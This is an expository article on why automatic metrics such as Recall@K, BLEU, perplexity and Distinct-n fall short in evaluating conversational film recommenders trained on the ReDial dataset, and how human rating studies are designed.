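# Why automatic metrics miss the quality of conversational recommender systems, and what human evaluation adds

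## What conversational recommenders are and how papers compare them

A conversational recommender system (CRS) is software that helps a person, called the seeker, find an item such as a film, a restaurant or a phone through a dialogue of several turns. Most online recommenders work in one step, using what a customer has bought or played to fill a page with suggestions. *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues, 2021) describes three limitations of this approach. Past purchases reveal little about someone who rarely buys a smartphone, the right suggestion may depend on the occasion, and many people work out what they want only while they look at the options. In a dialogue, the system can ask seekers about their needs and preferences.

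Suppose a seeker types that she wants a film for tonight, and the system asks what she has enjoyed lately. She names *Alien*. The system suggests *The Thing*, because it also traps a small crew with a monster. She has seen it and would like something less bloody, so the system offers *Moon*. To get this far, the system had to extract a preference from an ordinary sentence, choose between asking and suggesting, pick a film, and phrase a reply that followed from her last message. Jannach (2022), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, notes that when a seeker abandons the dialogue, the cause could lie in any of these steps.

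The idea of a conversational recommender goes back to the late 1970s, when the computer scientist Elaine Rich envisioned a computerized librarian that would ask readers about their personality and tastes before suggesting books. In many later systems, developers defined by hand the states a dialogue could be in and the moves between them, and they often gave users buttons and forms instead of free text. In one common design, the system showed an item early on and let the user select a ready-made criticism, such as a request for something cheaper.

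An end-to-end system replaces most of that hand-written logic with a model that learns from recorded dialogues which replies tend to follow which messages. Jannach and Manzoor (2020), in *End-to-End Learning for Conversational Recommendation*, explain that this is attractive because developers have to encode far less knowledge themselves and the system should improve as more dialogues come in. However, developers have less control over the system. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, observe that a developer can dictate everything a rule-based system does, whereas a neural network is a black box. They also identify retrieval-based systems, which pick a reply from a stock of existing ones, and systems that use large language models and need little or no training data of their own.

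### ReDial

End-to-end systems need recorded dialogues, and before 2018 no large public set of real recommendation dialogues existed. In *Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations*, Li, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2018) introduced ReDial, the first such set. They paired workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, made one the seeker and the other the recommender, and had them type to each other about films. They asked each pair to exchange at least roughly ten messages, mention at least four different films, use formal language, and discuss only films. Workers marked each film with an @ sign and chose its title from a list, so the data record which film came up and when. Both workers also filled in a short form for every film, recording whether the recommender had suggested it, whether the seeker had seen it, and whether the seeker liked it. Each worker earned 50 cents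 per finished conversation.

The 956 workers produced 10,006 dialogues containing 182,150 messages. They mentioned films 51,699 times, or about five times per dialogue; the task required four. Recommenders made 35,421 of those mentions and seekers made the rest.

The instructions shaped the data. Jannach and Manzoor found that many dialogues run only a little past the minimum length. Seekers mostly convey their taste by naming films, and much less often by naming a genre or director. Recommenders answer with more titles and seldom explain why a film would suit. Jannach and Manzoor judged nine dialogues in a sample of 70 to be broken. In one, the seeker wanted no recommendation and told the other worker which film he would like to watch. Seekers marked 81% of the films as liked and only 4.9% as disliked. A system trained on ReDial therefore gets few examples of people asking for a genre, questioning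 a suggestion or turning one down.

### Four systems that recur

Li and colleagues built the first system on ReDial. Later papers call it DeepCRS or just "ReDial", which is also the dataset's name. It guesses from the dialogue whether the seeker liked each film mentioned, feeds those guesses to a recommender already trained on 26 million ratings from the website MovieLens, and switches between ordinary words and film titles as it writes a reply. Li and colleagues concede that it can't help a seeker who just asks for "a good sci-fi movie", because its recommender takes only films as input.

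Chen, Lin and colleagues (2019) tried to address that weakness in *Towards Knowledge-Based Recommender Dialog System*. Their system, KBRD, links the seeker's words to entries in DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, so that an actor or a genre can lead to a film. This extra information matters because in 62.8% of the test cases at most two films had been mentioned. KBRD also raises the probability of words that go with the films under discussion, such as "creepy", "gory" and "scary" for *The Shining*.

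*Improving Conversational Recommender Systems via Knowledge Graph based Semantic Fusion* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces KGSF. This model adds a second knowledge source, ConceptNet, which records relations between everyday words. During training, it learns similar internal representations for words and films that occur in the same conversation. This is meant to help it use a word like "scary" to find suitable films even when the seeker has named none.

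*Towards Retrieval-based Conversational Recommendation* (Manzoor and Jannach, 2021) describes CRB-CRS, a system that composes almost nothing itself. It searches ReDial for seeker messages similar to the current one and collects the replies that human recommenders gave to them. It ranks those replies by how natural their word sequences look and by whether a recommendation or small talk is appropriate at that point. Then it swaps in a film similar to the last one the seeker mentioned, or one from the genre the seeker asked for.

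### The offline test

Jannach's survey of the field describes three ways to evaluate a CRS. In a field test, real customers use a live system, usually in an A/B test, where the company randomly assigns each customer a version and compares sales or engagement. Field tests are the most informative of the three, but few academics have a live system to experiment on, and a bad version can make customers lose trust in the company. In a user study, recruited people such as students or crowdworkers try out a prototype or judge its replies. In an offline test, no people take part, and a program computes scores from recorded data.

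The papers that introduced DeepCRS, KBRD and KGSF rely mainly on offline scores and add a small panel of human judges. None includes a field test or conversations between the system and study participants.

Bernard and Balog describe the offline procedure in three steps. First, the experimenter takes a dialogue that was not used in training (ReDial sets aside a tenth of its dialogues, about 1,000) and cuts it off after one of the seeker's turns, which leaves a dialogue situation. Then the system receives this situation and returns a reply and a ranked list of films. Finally, a program compares this output with the reference response, which is what the human recommender said at that point. In *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset* (2026), as in the earlier work on KGSF, every recommender turn is a separate test case, so one dialogue yields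 several. The next test case continues the dialogue with the human recommender's recorded reply and the seeker's response to it, not with the system's reply.

For the recommendations, the usual score is Recall@K, the share of cases in which the reference film is among the system's top K suggestions. For the text there are several:

- BLEU counts the word sequences that a reply shares with the reference response.
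- Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds the text. Researchers use it as a stand-in for fluency, and lower is better.
- Distinct-n measures how varied the n-word sequences in a system's replies are.

The program averages each score over the test cases, and the researchers list the averages in a table with those of the baselines, which are older or simpler systems. The new system's row usually comes last, in bold.

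In one dialogue that Li and colleagues reproduce, a seeker wanted something suspenseful but clean enough for the family, liked the sound of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and asked what else there was. The human recommender proposed *Planet of the Apes*, and DeepCRS suggested two *Star Wars* films. The baseline, a general dialogue model called HRED, asked whether the seeker had seen *The Last House on the Left*, a notoriously violent horror film. Under Recall@K, only *Planet of the Apes* is correct here, so a system whose top K lacks it scores zero on this turn, whether it offers *Star Wars* or the horror film.

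### The original evaluations

Li and colleagues evaluated the parts of DeepCRS separately. They measured how well it guessed seekers' opinions and how closely it predicted their ratings, and they asked people to judge its replies. Ten participants each read ten real dialogues. At each of the 56 points where the human recommender had spoken, they ranked the human's reply, DeepCRS's and HRED's, shown in random order. Over the 560 rankings, the human's reply came first 349 times, DeepCRS's 267 times and HRED's 223 times. Those counts add up to 839, so ties for first place were common.

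This ranking puts DeepCRS ahead of HRED and behind a person, but Jannach and Manzoor object that a ranking doesn't show whether the better system is any good. Li and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this evaluation, calling a live conversation with a human the ultimate test and leaving it for future work.

With KBRD the evaluation took on the form that later papers copied. KBRD had the reference film in its top ten in 16.3% of cases, against 12.9% for DeepCRS. Its perplexity was 17.9 against 28.1, and its Distinct-4 score 0.45 against 0.13. Ten annotators with some knowledge of linguistics then scored replies from 100 test dialogues for consistency with the dialogue so far, on a scale from 1 to 3. KBRD averaged 1.99 and DeepCRS 1.73. (Chen and colleagues put the gap at 0.22 in their text, but their table makes it 0.26, which also fits the 15% advantage they state.)

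KBRD won, but its 1.99 is the middle of the scale, and Chen and colleagues give no breakdown of the ratings behind it. The choice of baseline matters more. They had also built a stronger baseline, DeepCRS with a Transformer (the neural network design behind most current language models) as its dialogue part. It practically tied with KBRD on perplexity, at 18.0, and reached 0.39 on Distinct-4, but the annotators never saw its replies. Chen and colleagues explain that Transformer replies look so different from DeepCRS's that annotators who knew the models might have told them apart. That is a fair reason, but it means the annotators compared KBRD only with the baseline it had already beaten by a wide margin on every automatic score.

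A year later, Zhou and colleagues used KBRD as a baseline for their own system, KGSF. KGSF reached 18.3% on Recall@10 against KBRD's 15.0%, and its lead grew when no film had been mentioned yet. In those cases KGSF reached 17.4% and KBRD 8.5%, which was below the 9.7% achieved by ranking films by popularity. Zhou and colleagues did not use BLEU because, they argued, a reply can recommend well without resembling the reference response. Instead, three annotators scored replies from 100 dialogues for fluency and informativeness, each from 0 to 2. KGSF scored highest on both, with 1.54 for fluency and 1.40 for informativeness.

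Among the older systems in that study, DeepCRS scored higher for fluency (1.37) than KBRD (1.18). This is odd because KBRD had much better perplexity, the stand-in for fluency, in the 2019 paper. Different replies and judges may explain some of the discrepancy.

Manzoor and Jannach dropped the formula for CRB-CRS and relied on ratings from 90 crowdworkers.

### Current practice

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) still follow this formula in *Multi-Type Context-Aware Conversational Recommender Systems via Mixture-of-Experts*. They propose MCCRS, which draws on the dialogue, DBpedia and film reviews. They report Recall@1, @10 and @50 and Distinct-2, -3 and -4, then have three annotators score fluency and informativeness from 0 to 2. MCCRS scores 1.66 for fluency and 1.59 for informativeness, and the runner-up scores 1.58 and 1.51. The baselines include DeepCRS, KBRD and KGSF. Zou and colleagues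 say they left out systems that use large pre-trained language models because the task settings differ. Their annotators rated KBRD slightly more fluent than DeepCRS (1.31 to 1.25), whereas Zhou and colleagues got the opposite order with the same scale and number of judges.

Raj, Jha and colleagues (2026) argue in *HARPO* that Recall@K and BLEU are proxies that only weakly reflect what users want. Their system builds on a language model and compares several lines of reasoning before it recommends anything. Yet Recall@K still comes first in their main table, and the table's scores for user satisfaction and engagement come from the reward model they used to train HARPO. They report a correlation of 0.73 between that model's satisfaction score and human ratings. Three expert annotators also rated 200 samples per dataset on a five-point scale. On ReDial, they rated the quality of HARPO's recommendations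 0.55 points above that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Raj and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their evaluation "relies primarily on automatic metrics". *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset* goes further in this direction by leaving the text of the replies out of the comparison.

Because the same baselines return year after year, their scores can be lined up across papers. These are the Recall@10 figures on ReDial, in percent:

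| Paper | DeepCRS | KBRD | KGSF | Paper's own new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 12.9 | 16.3 | – | 16.3 (KBRD) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 14.0 | 15.0 | 18.3 | 18.3 (KGSF) |
| Zou and colleagues | 12.9 | 15.0 | 18.3 | 25.0 (MCCRS) |
| Raj and colleagues | – | 16.7 | 18.1 | 29.8 (HARPO) |

KBRD's lead over DeepCRS is 3.4 points in the paper that introduced KBRD, but 1.0 point in a paper presenting a model meant to outperform it. Raj and colleagues reran the baselines from the official code. Zou and colleagues seem to have taken their baseline figures from earlier papers, since their recall figures for DeepCRS match Chen and colleagues' to the last digit, and those for KBRD and KGSF match Zhou and colleagues'. Both Raj's and Zou's teams give 51,699 as the number of different films in ReDial, but that is Li and colleagues' count of film mentions.

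The large jumps in the right-hand column hold up despite this kind of discrepancy, but small ones may not. For example, MCCRS beats its closest rival on Recall@10 by 0.6 points, while the published figures for KBRD alone differ by 1.7.

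## What automatic metrics measure and what they miss

Even if every team got the same scores for the same baselines, a results table would show only which system scores higher. Whether a higher score means seekers are better off depends on what the score measures. Most of the tables rely on four metrics. In *A Conversation is Worth A Thousand Recommendations*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) counted the papers on systems trained with real dialogues that use each metric, and found Recall@K in 19, Distinct-n in 18, BLEU in 15 and perplexity in 9.

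### The four formulas

Recall@K needs only a film and a list. Suppose there are $T$ test cases. In case $t$ the human recommender named the film $i_t$, and the first $K$ films on the system's ranked list form the set $L_t$. Then

$$\text{Recall@}K = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}(i_t \in L_t)$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the human's film is on the list and 0 if it isn't, however the reply is worded. Chen and colleagues explain that KBRD, for example, has a switch like DeepCRS's between ordinary words and film titles. It can therefore score a hit on a turn where its reply mentions no film.

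BLEU comes from research on machine translation. It compares n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. Let $r$ be the reference response, $\hat{r}$ the system's reply, and $h(k, r)$ the number of times the n-gram $k$ occurs in $r$. The share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference is

$$P_n = \frac{\sum_k \min\big(h(k,r),\,h(k,\hat{r})\big)}{\sum_k h(k,\hat{r})}$$

Because of the minimum, a reply gains nothing by repeating a word more often than the reference does. BLEU-N takes the geometric mean of these shares for all lengths up to N and multiplies it by a brevity penalty $b$:

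$$\text{BLEU-}N = b\cdot\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_n\Big)$$

The penalty is 1 for a reply at least as long as the reference and $e^{\,1-|r|/|\hat{r}|}$ for a shorter one, where $|r|$ is the number of words in $r$. Without it, a one-word reply could get the maximum score. Because the mean is geometric, a reply that shares no word pair with the reference gets a BLEU-2 of zero, unless the researcher adds a small smoothing constant. Researchers usually pool the counts over the whole test set before dividing. The formula doesn't include the seeker's messages or the meanings of words.

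Perplexity is a function of the probabilities that a language model gives to the words $w_1,\dots,w_M$ of a text, given the dialogue so far, $d$:

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(w_m \mid w_1,\dots,w_{m-1},d)\Big)$$

A perplexity of 18 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as in a choice among 18 equally likely words. Perplexity is usually computed by running the system under test on a human's reference response, so it measures how well the system predicts a crowdworker's wording and does not take into account the reply the system would have written. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) left perplexity out of its study of dialogue metrics because it gives no score for a single reply and doesn't work for systems that retrieve ready-made replies.

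Distinct-n is the simplest of the four:

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different n-grams in all the replies}}{\text{total number of n-grams in all the replies}}$$

Some implementations divide by the number of replies instead, which can push the score above 1. Neither version uses the reference or the dialogue, so shuffling a system's replies among the seekers at random would not change the score.

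### An example, scored by hand

Here is an invented example, modelled on the ReDial dialogue about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The seeker loved that film and wants something similar. The reference response is "you can try planet of the apes it is quite suspenseful". Reply A is "you can try the secret life of pets it is quite suspenseful", which recommends an animated comedy about pets. Reply B is "solaris would suit you", which recommends a slow, brooding film set on a space station. Assume that each system also puts the film it recommends at the top of its ranking.

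| | Reply A (*The Secret Life of Pets*) | Reply B (*Solaris*) |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the reference | 9 of 12 | 1 of 4 |
| Word pairs shared | 5 of 11 | 0 of 3 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.17 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Recall@1 | 0 | 0 |

Reply A's BLEU-2 is the square root of 9/12 × 5/11. Two of its nine shared words are "the" and "of", which happen to occur in both film titles. Reply B shares no word pair with the reference, so its BLEU-2 is zero. Its single-word score is only 0.04, because it is short and worded differently.

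Recall@1 doesn't separate the two replies, since neither film is *Planet of the Apes*. Distinct-2 doesn't either, because all 14 word pairs in the two replies are different, which gives a perfect score of 1. BLEU is higher for A, although a seeker would see at once that B is the better reply.

The result gets worse if the researcher hides the titles. Some systems write a placeholder where a title belongs and fill it in afterwards, according to the survey by Li, Hu and colleagues. Scoring the text before the titles are filled in removes the only error in reply A, which was the film. Reply A becomes "you can try FILM it is quite suspenseful", which is identical to the masked reference, so its BLEU is 1. Reply B becomes "FILM would suit you" and still has a BLEU-2 of zero.

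### One right answer

Many films would suit someone who loved *2001*, but the test counts only the one a crowdworker thought of. Bernard and Balog found that more than 80% of ReDial's test cases have a single target film. They argue that this underestimates the systems, since few people who ask for a recommendation have one specific film in mind.

Recall appears to underestimate recommendation quality by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues reported a Recall@1 of 3.0% for KBRD, which, read literally, means its first choice was wrong 97 times in 100. But in *Conversational Recommendation based on End-to-end Learning* (Manzoor and Jannach, 2021), annotators accepted more than half of the films KBRD had recommended.

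Sometimes there is no reason to prefer the reference film to any other, because crowdworkers often have no particular film preferences. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders* (He, Steck and colleagues, 2023) quotes a ReDial worker who, when asked about film preferences, answered: "Whatever Whatever I'm open to any suggestion." In such a dialogue, Recall@K measures whether the system can guess which film one crowdworker would mention to another.

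This handicap lowers some systems' scores more than others, so it can distort the ranking as well as the absolute figures. A system scores higher by naming the films that crowdworkers tend to name, whether or not they suit the seeker. He et al. report that the most popular films in ReDial, such as *Avengers: Infinity War*, each make up around 2% of the reference films. A program that recommended *Avengers: Infinity War* to everybody would therefore have a Recall@1 of about 2%, close to the 2.3% that Chen et al. measured for DeepCRS.

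Metrics that score the wording of a reply have the same problem. Liu and colleagues give an example in which one friend suggests a film for tonight and the other, in the recorded reply, would rather do something active. A system that instead accepts and mentions a new film about Turing has given a sensible answer, but its BLEU score is zero.

Collecting several references for each turn is expensive and may help only modestly. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a variant of BLEU that used several references, each rated by people, had a weak to moderate correlation with human judgement. Ordinary BLEU did not correlate strongly even with the extra references. *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (Zhang and Balog, 2020) cites a finding that automatic scores track human judgement well only where the reference texts are of high quality. ReDial may not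 meet that condition, since its references are crowdworkers' chat messages.

### Credit for repeating a film

Researchers usually count every film that the human recommender mentions as a recommendation, but people also mention films just to discuss them. In an example from He and colleagues, *Terminator* comes up early in a conversation, and the recommender mentions it again at the sixth turn while discussing it. That second mention is counted as the correct recommendation, so a system gets credit for suggesting *Terminator* to someone who has just been talking about it.

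He and colleagues checked how much this matters with a trivial baseline that copies the films already mentioned in the conversation, most recent first. It beat most of the earlier models under the standard test. When they counted only films that were new to the conversation, the number of top-ranked hits fell by more than 60% on average across the models they tested, which included DeepCRS, KBRD and KGSF.

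Some repeats may be real recommendations, for instance when a recommender returns to an earlier title as a final choice. He et al. checked examples by hand and concluded that the repeats are more likely to be discussion. Either way, a seeker gets little from a system that repeats the titles she has just typed.

They then removed the repeated films from both the training and the test data and retrained the older systems. Large language models not trained on these dialogues now did best on all three datasets in the study. The repeated films are a much more serious problem than the discrepancies between published baseline figures, because they affect what the systems learn as well as how researchers rank them. Training on the unmodified ReDial data rewards a system for naming films that the seeker already knows about.

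### Lists that no reply could contain

A chat reply can comfortably suggest one film, or perhaps two or three, but papers typically report Recall@K for K of 1, 10 and 50, and sometimes 25. Bernard and Balog found no clear reason in the literature to go above 10. They suspect that papers use large values because there is only one target film, which makes hits at K = 1 so rare that the score barely separates one system from another.

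Chen and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. KBRD leads DeepCRS by 5.1 points at K = 50 (33.8% against 28.7%), but only 0.7 of those points come from the film at the top of the list (3.0% against 2.3% at K = 1). Another 2.7 come from positions 2 to 10, and 1.7 from positions 11 to 50, which no seeker would see in a conversation. A larger K makes it easier to show that two systems differ, but the difference has less to do with what the seeker reads.

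### Turns scored one at a time

In offline tests, each test case starts from the recorded dialogue, so a system never has to continue from its own last reply. Suppose it asks which genre the seeker likes, ignores the answer and asks again. The test replaces its first question with the human recommender's sensible message before the second turn begins. Recall@K and BLEU therefore don't measure how well a system's own turns fit together.

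Averaging the scores makes this worse, and papers seldom state how they do it. Bernard and Balog inferred the method from the code of CRSLab, a widely used toolkit for building and testing these systems. CRSLab averages over all the recommendation turns in the test set without first computing a score for each dialogue. A system that fails completely in some conversations and does well in others can therefore get the same score as one that is mediocre in all of them.

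Zhang and Balog accept that single-turn tests are reusable and good for comparing ways of choosing a reply, but point out that these tests don't measure how useful the system is overall or whether people like the flow of the dialogue. There is some evidence that satisfaction with a single turn and satisfaction with a whole dialogue depend on different things. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*, had crowdworkers rate 600 turns and 200 whole dialogues from ReDial. For single turns, satisfaction correlated strongly with the relevance of the recommendation (a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement). For whole dialogues, it correlated most strongly with whether the recommender had interested the seeker in a new film (0.62) and whether the dialogue had achieved its purpose (0.60).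 Recall@K measures relevance at best, and one can't compute from isolated turns whether a dialogue achieved its purpose.

### Do the scores agree with people?

Critics of BLEU still most often cite a study by Liu and colleagues of ordinary dialogue, without recommendations. The researchers took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with technical problems. Each conversation came with five candidate replies: one written by a person, one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, and three from different systems, including HRED. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. After dropping two volunteers who agreed too little with the others, the researchers compared the ratings with BLEU and several other automatic scores, some of which compare word meanings as well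 as spelling.

On the Twitter replies, BLEU-2 had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. On the Ubuntu replies it was 0.04, and none of the scores had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings. The raters mostly agreed with each other. When Liu and colleagues split them into two random halves, the correlation between the halves was about 0.95 on both datasets.

Even the 0.36 was partly accidental, since it fell to 0.20 after they removed punctuation and very common words such as "the". Replies that differed a lot in length from the reference also scored lower on BLEU-1, averaging 0.10 against 0.17 for the rest, although people rated the two groups about the same (2.57 and 2.66). Only four replies scored above a billionth on BLEU-4, the most common version.

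The scores that compare word meanings were more worrying. On the same Ubuntu data, they separated stronger from weaker systems clearly and consistently, with narrow margins of error, but had no detectable relation to human judgement. A reader who saw only the scores would have thought the metrics were working. This is the main reason to be suspicious of a steady rise in a metric that nobody has checked against people.

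The study by Liu and colleagues is now ten years old. It covers 100 replies per dataset, its raters all came from one department, and its systems are far weaker than current ones. Liu and colleagues also expected BLEU to do better in narrower tasks, where the content of a reply is already set and the system only has to put it into words. The correlations of 0.36 and 0.04 therefore can't be assumed to hold for film recommendation.

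More recent work, mostly on Recall@K, reaches a similar conclusion. Bernard and Balog found almost no relation between Recall@1 and how satisfied people were after talking to the systems. *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset* rescored several models with measures that don't assume a single target film and that account for dialogue length. On these measures, models with similar Recall@1 differed substantially, and some with lower Recall@1 did better.

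### Where the sentences came from

Perplexity and Distinct-n are supposed to measure how well a system writes. Manzoor and Jannach asked whether DeepCRS and KBRD write anything. They sampled 70 ReDial dialogues at random and ran both systems on them, using the code that the original developers had published. DeepCRS produced 399 replies and KBRD 359. (KBRD sometimes returned nothing. Its developers explained that it stays silent when the latest message has taught it nothing new.)

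A program then compared every reply with the sentences in the training data, looking for exact matches and near matches. A near match had to contain the same words, each the same number of times, but their order could differ.

| | DeepCRS | KBRD |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 399 | 359 |
| Distinct sentences among them | 46 | 159 |
| Identical to a training sentence | 44 | 87 |
| Same words in a different order | 2 | 59 |
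| New | 0 | 5 |
| Broken | 0 | 11 |

(KBRD's last four figures add up to 162, three more than its 159 distinct sentences. The discrepancy is too small to matter here.)

DeepCRS used each of its 46 sentences almost nine times on average, and all of them came from training data that crowdworkers wrote in 2018, so any fluency in its English comes from them. KBRD used more distinct sentences, but about nine in ten also came from the training data, and it produced more broken sentences than new ones. Manzoor and Jannach conclude that both systems behave more like retrieval systems than text generators, and that linguistic scores for them don't measure any quality specific to the system.

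Researchers who compute perplexity are scoring human sentences whether they use the reference responses or the systems' replies, because the replies are nearly always human sentences too. The same is probably true of some human ratings. When annotators score DeepCRS and KBRD for fluency, as they did in the papers on KGSF and MCCRS, they are mostly grading sentences that a person wrote.

Distinct-n did somewhat better in the test because it reflected a real difference in repetitiveness. KBRD had scored far higher than DeepCRS on Distinct-4, and it did use more different sentences. But copying a wider range of sentences raises the score just as writing new ones would, and garbled sentences can raise it too, because their word sequences are usually unique.

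Some copying is expected, because many of the replies were greetings and goodbyes, and a person who types "hello" also repeats a sentence from the training data. Copying can also produce a good reply when the human sentence fits the conversation, and CRB-CRS copies by design. But both systems came with claims about the quality of their language generation, and the scores behind those claims could not show that the systems generated hardly any new sentences.

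### What the metrics are good for

Automatic scores take almost no effort to compute, and anyone with the same data and code can check them. A team choosing among fifty versions of a model can't have people evaluate each one. Jannach criticizes relying on offline tests but still considers them useful for ruling out algorithms that predict poorly.

Automatic metrics can reveal some failures without human judges. For example, KBRD scored below a simple popularity ranking in cases where no film had been mentioned yet. Losing to a trivial baseline on the same test is strong evidence of a problem, but a high score is much weaker evidence of quality.

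Metrics also suit tasks within a system that have a definite right answer, such as recognizing *Alien* as a film title in the seeker's message, transcribing speech, or deciding whether a message is a question, a refusal or a greeting. Even Recall@50 makes sense for a component that draws up a shortlist for another component to choose from, because the second component receives all 50 films.

Jannach also notes that shared benchmarks have driven progress in neighbouring fields, though they can narrow research to a few tasks and scores. He is more worried about papers that evaluate systems only this way. Of the 127 papers on conversational recommenders he reviewed, about 30% relied entirely on computational experiments, and only about 10% combined two or more kinds of evaluation.

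### Systems built on large language models

Manzoor and Jannach's 2021 copying test covers two systems that learned to hold a dialogue from about 10,000 conversations. The result probably doesn't carry over to a large language model prompted with the dialogue and an instruction, as in He and colleagues' experiments. Such a model learned to write from far more text, so there is no particular reason to expect it to answer in the words of ReDial's crowdworkers.

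A language model may also copy from its training data. ReDial has been public since 2018, so that data may include its test dialogues, along with the reference films. He et al. guarded against this in the dataset they collected from Reddit by testing on conversations from December 2022, after the release of one of the OpenAI models they used and after the stated training cut-off of the other. ReDial is now too old for this precaution, so a high Recall@K on it could partly reflect memorisation.

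Comparing fluency is no longer useful when nearly every system writes fluent English. BLEU may become misleading, because its score can drop as a reply gets more helpful. If a language model recommends *Solaris* and adds two sentences on what the film has in common with *2001*, most of those words will be missing from the crowdworker's short message, which lowers the score.

Recall@K depends on the list of films in the dataset, but language models also suggest titles outside that list. When He and colleagues discarded those suggestions, GPT-4's Recall@1 on ReDial rose from 4.3% to 4.6%. Around 95% of the titles suggested by the two OpenAI models matched an entry in the film database IMDb. The rest may have included spelling variants and invented titles. Recall@K counts a good film outside the dataset as a miss, just like a film that doesn't exist.

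Systems such as UniCRS fall between these two generations. They start from a language model that already writes English and then train on recommendation dialogues. Whether that training makes their replies more like the crowdworkers' sentences is an open question, which a short program could settle by comparing the systems' replies with ReDial's training dialogues.

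## What human judges are asked, and how a rating study is run

A reader sees at once that *The Secret Life of Pets* is a poor suggestion for someone who loved *2001*. Most papers on new systems use a few human readers, but the readers' judgments depend on what they are asked. Someone asked to rate only the grammar will give full marks to a well-written reply that recommends the wrong film.

### The qualities that judges rate

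Judges are most often asked about fluency. For *Improving Conversational Recommender System via Contextual and Time-Aware Modeling* (2022), two crowdworkers rated whether each reply was in proper English and easy to understand. *Improving Items and Contexts Understanding with Descriptive Graph for Conversational Recommendation* (2023) gave annotators examples of a reply that should score 3, the top score ("How about Air Force One (1997)?"), and one that should score 1 (a garbled, incomprehensible sentence). Researchers need human ratings because perplexity and Distinct-n don't reliably show whether a system's own replies read well.

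Researchers define fluency differently. In *Knowledge Graphs and Pre-trained Language Models enhanced Representation Learning* (2023), fluency also covered whether a reply was coherent and logical. A grammatical reply that made no sense at that point in the conversation could lose marks there but get full marks in the other two studies, so fluency scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

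Coherence, which Chen and colleagues called consistency, is how well a reply follows from the dialogue so far. In *Towards a Unified Conversational Recommendation System* (2023), annotators checked whether replies stayed on the theme of the conversation without abrupt shifts. BLEU and Distinct-n are computed without the seeker's messages, so they can't show whether a reply answers the seeker or changes the subject.

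Informativeness is whether a reply contains anything worth reading. The crowdworkers who rated contextual and time-aware modeling treated "safe" replies (short, repetitive ones that would fit almost any conversation) as uninformative. A program can partly measure informativeness by counting the replies that name a film, but it can't easily tell whether what a reply says about the film is true or helps the particular seeker.

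Naturalness is harder to define, and it belongs more to a dialogue than to a sentence. Jannach and Chen (2022), in *Conversational Recommendation*, list some of what it demands of a system:

- responding to small talk
- letting either side take the lead
- coping when a seeker changes her mind or rejects a suggestion
- keeping track of what she said earlier

Most of these qualities appear only over several turns. People judge them against their own past conversations, a standard that no formula contains.

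The last two qualities, perceived usefulness and intention to reuse, concern the outcome. Pu, Chen and Hu (2011), in *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems*, define perceived usefulness as how much better a person finds using the recommender than managing without it, so the person who needed a film is the best judge of usefulness. Intention to reuse is a person's prediction of whether they will use the system again. Counting the people who return would be better evidence, but it requires a live system.

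### Rating the sentence and leaving out the film

Panels of annotators have mostly judged only the systems' language, while the recommendations were scored with Recall@K. KGSF and MCCRS were evaluated this way, as was the system in *Variational Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graphs for Conversational Recommendation* (2022). Manzoor and Jannach (2022) criticize this split in *INFACT*, and point out that many panels have only a few members and that some papers give no information about the judges' background.

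Under this division, the offline score is computed on a ranked list and annotators rate the wording of the reply, so nobody has to judge whether the film named in the reply suits the seeker. For example, "How about Air Force One (1997)?" is a fluent reply whether the seeker wants a thriller or a cartoon for a toddler.

Ratings of informativeness fill some of the gap. In the study with the *Air Force One* example, a reply got the top mark only if it contained relevant recommendations and some further information about them. The score therefore reflects both the suitability of the film and the amount of detail, and the published average doesn't show how much each contributed.

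Recent practice has changed only a little. For *HGCRS* (2026), three annotators rated 100 replies per dataset from each system, in shuffled order and without seeing the systems' names. They rated fluency, informativeness, and whether it was the right moment to recommend something. The last rating is a useful judgement about recommendation, but it doesn't cover the choice of film.

### One rating for the whole reply

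Manzoor and Jannach proposed rating replies for meaningfulness. A judge reads the dialogue so far and gives a single rating for how well the reply fits it, including any recommendation the reply makes. If a seeker asks for a romantic film and the system replies "have you seen Black Panther (2018)?", the reply should score badly even though the sentence itself is fine.

Manzoor, Cai and Jannach (2023), in *Factors Influencing the Perceived Meaningfulness of System Responses in Conversational Recommendation*, print the instructions they gave their raters. In paraphrase, there were four:

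1. The reply should be logical. If the seeker asks for a recommendation, for instance, the chatbot should make one.
2. It should be complete and grammatical.
3. Any film it recommends should match the preferences the seeker has stated. Raters should judge this from their own knowledge and expectations, and may look up genres and plots on a site such as IMDb.
4. If the reply recommends nothing, raters should judge it as an answer to the seeker's last message, keeping the rest of the dialogue in mind.

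Manzoor and Jannach deliberately let raters decide how to weigh these points, because they wanted raters' own perceptions and thought strict criteria unsuitable for conversation. They also favoured meaningfulness because crowdworkers can rate it without training, whereas questions about more complex qualities such as fluency might require extra instruction or particular skills.

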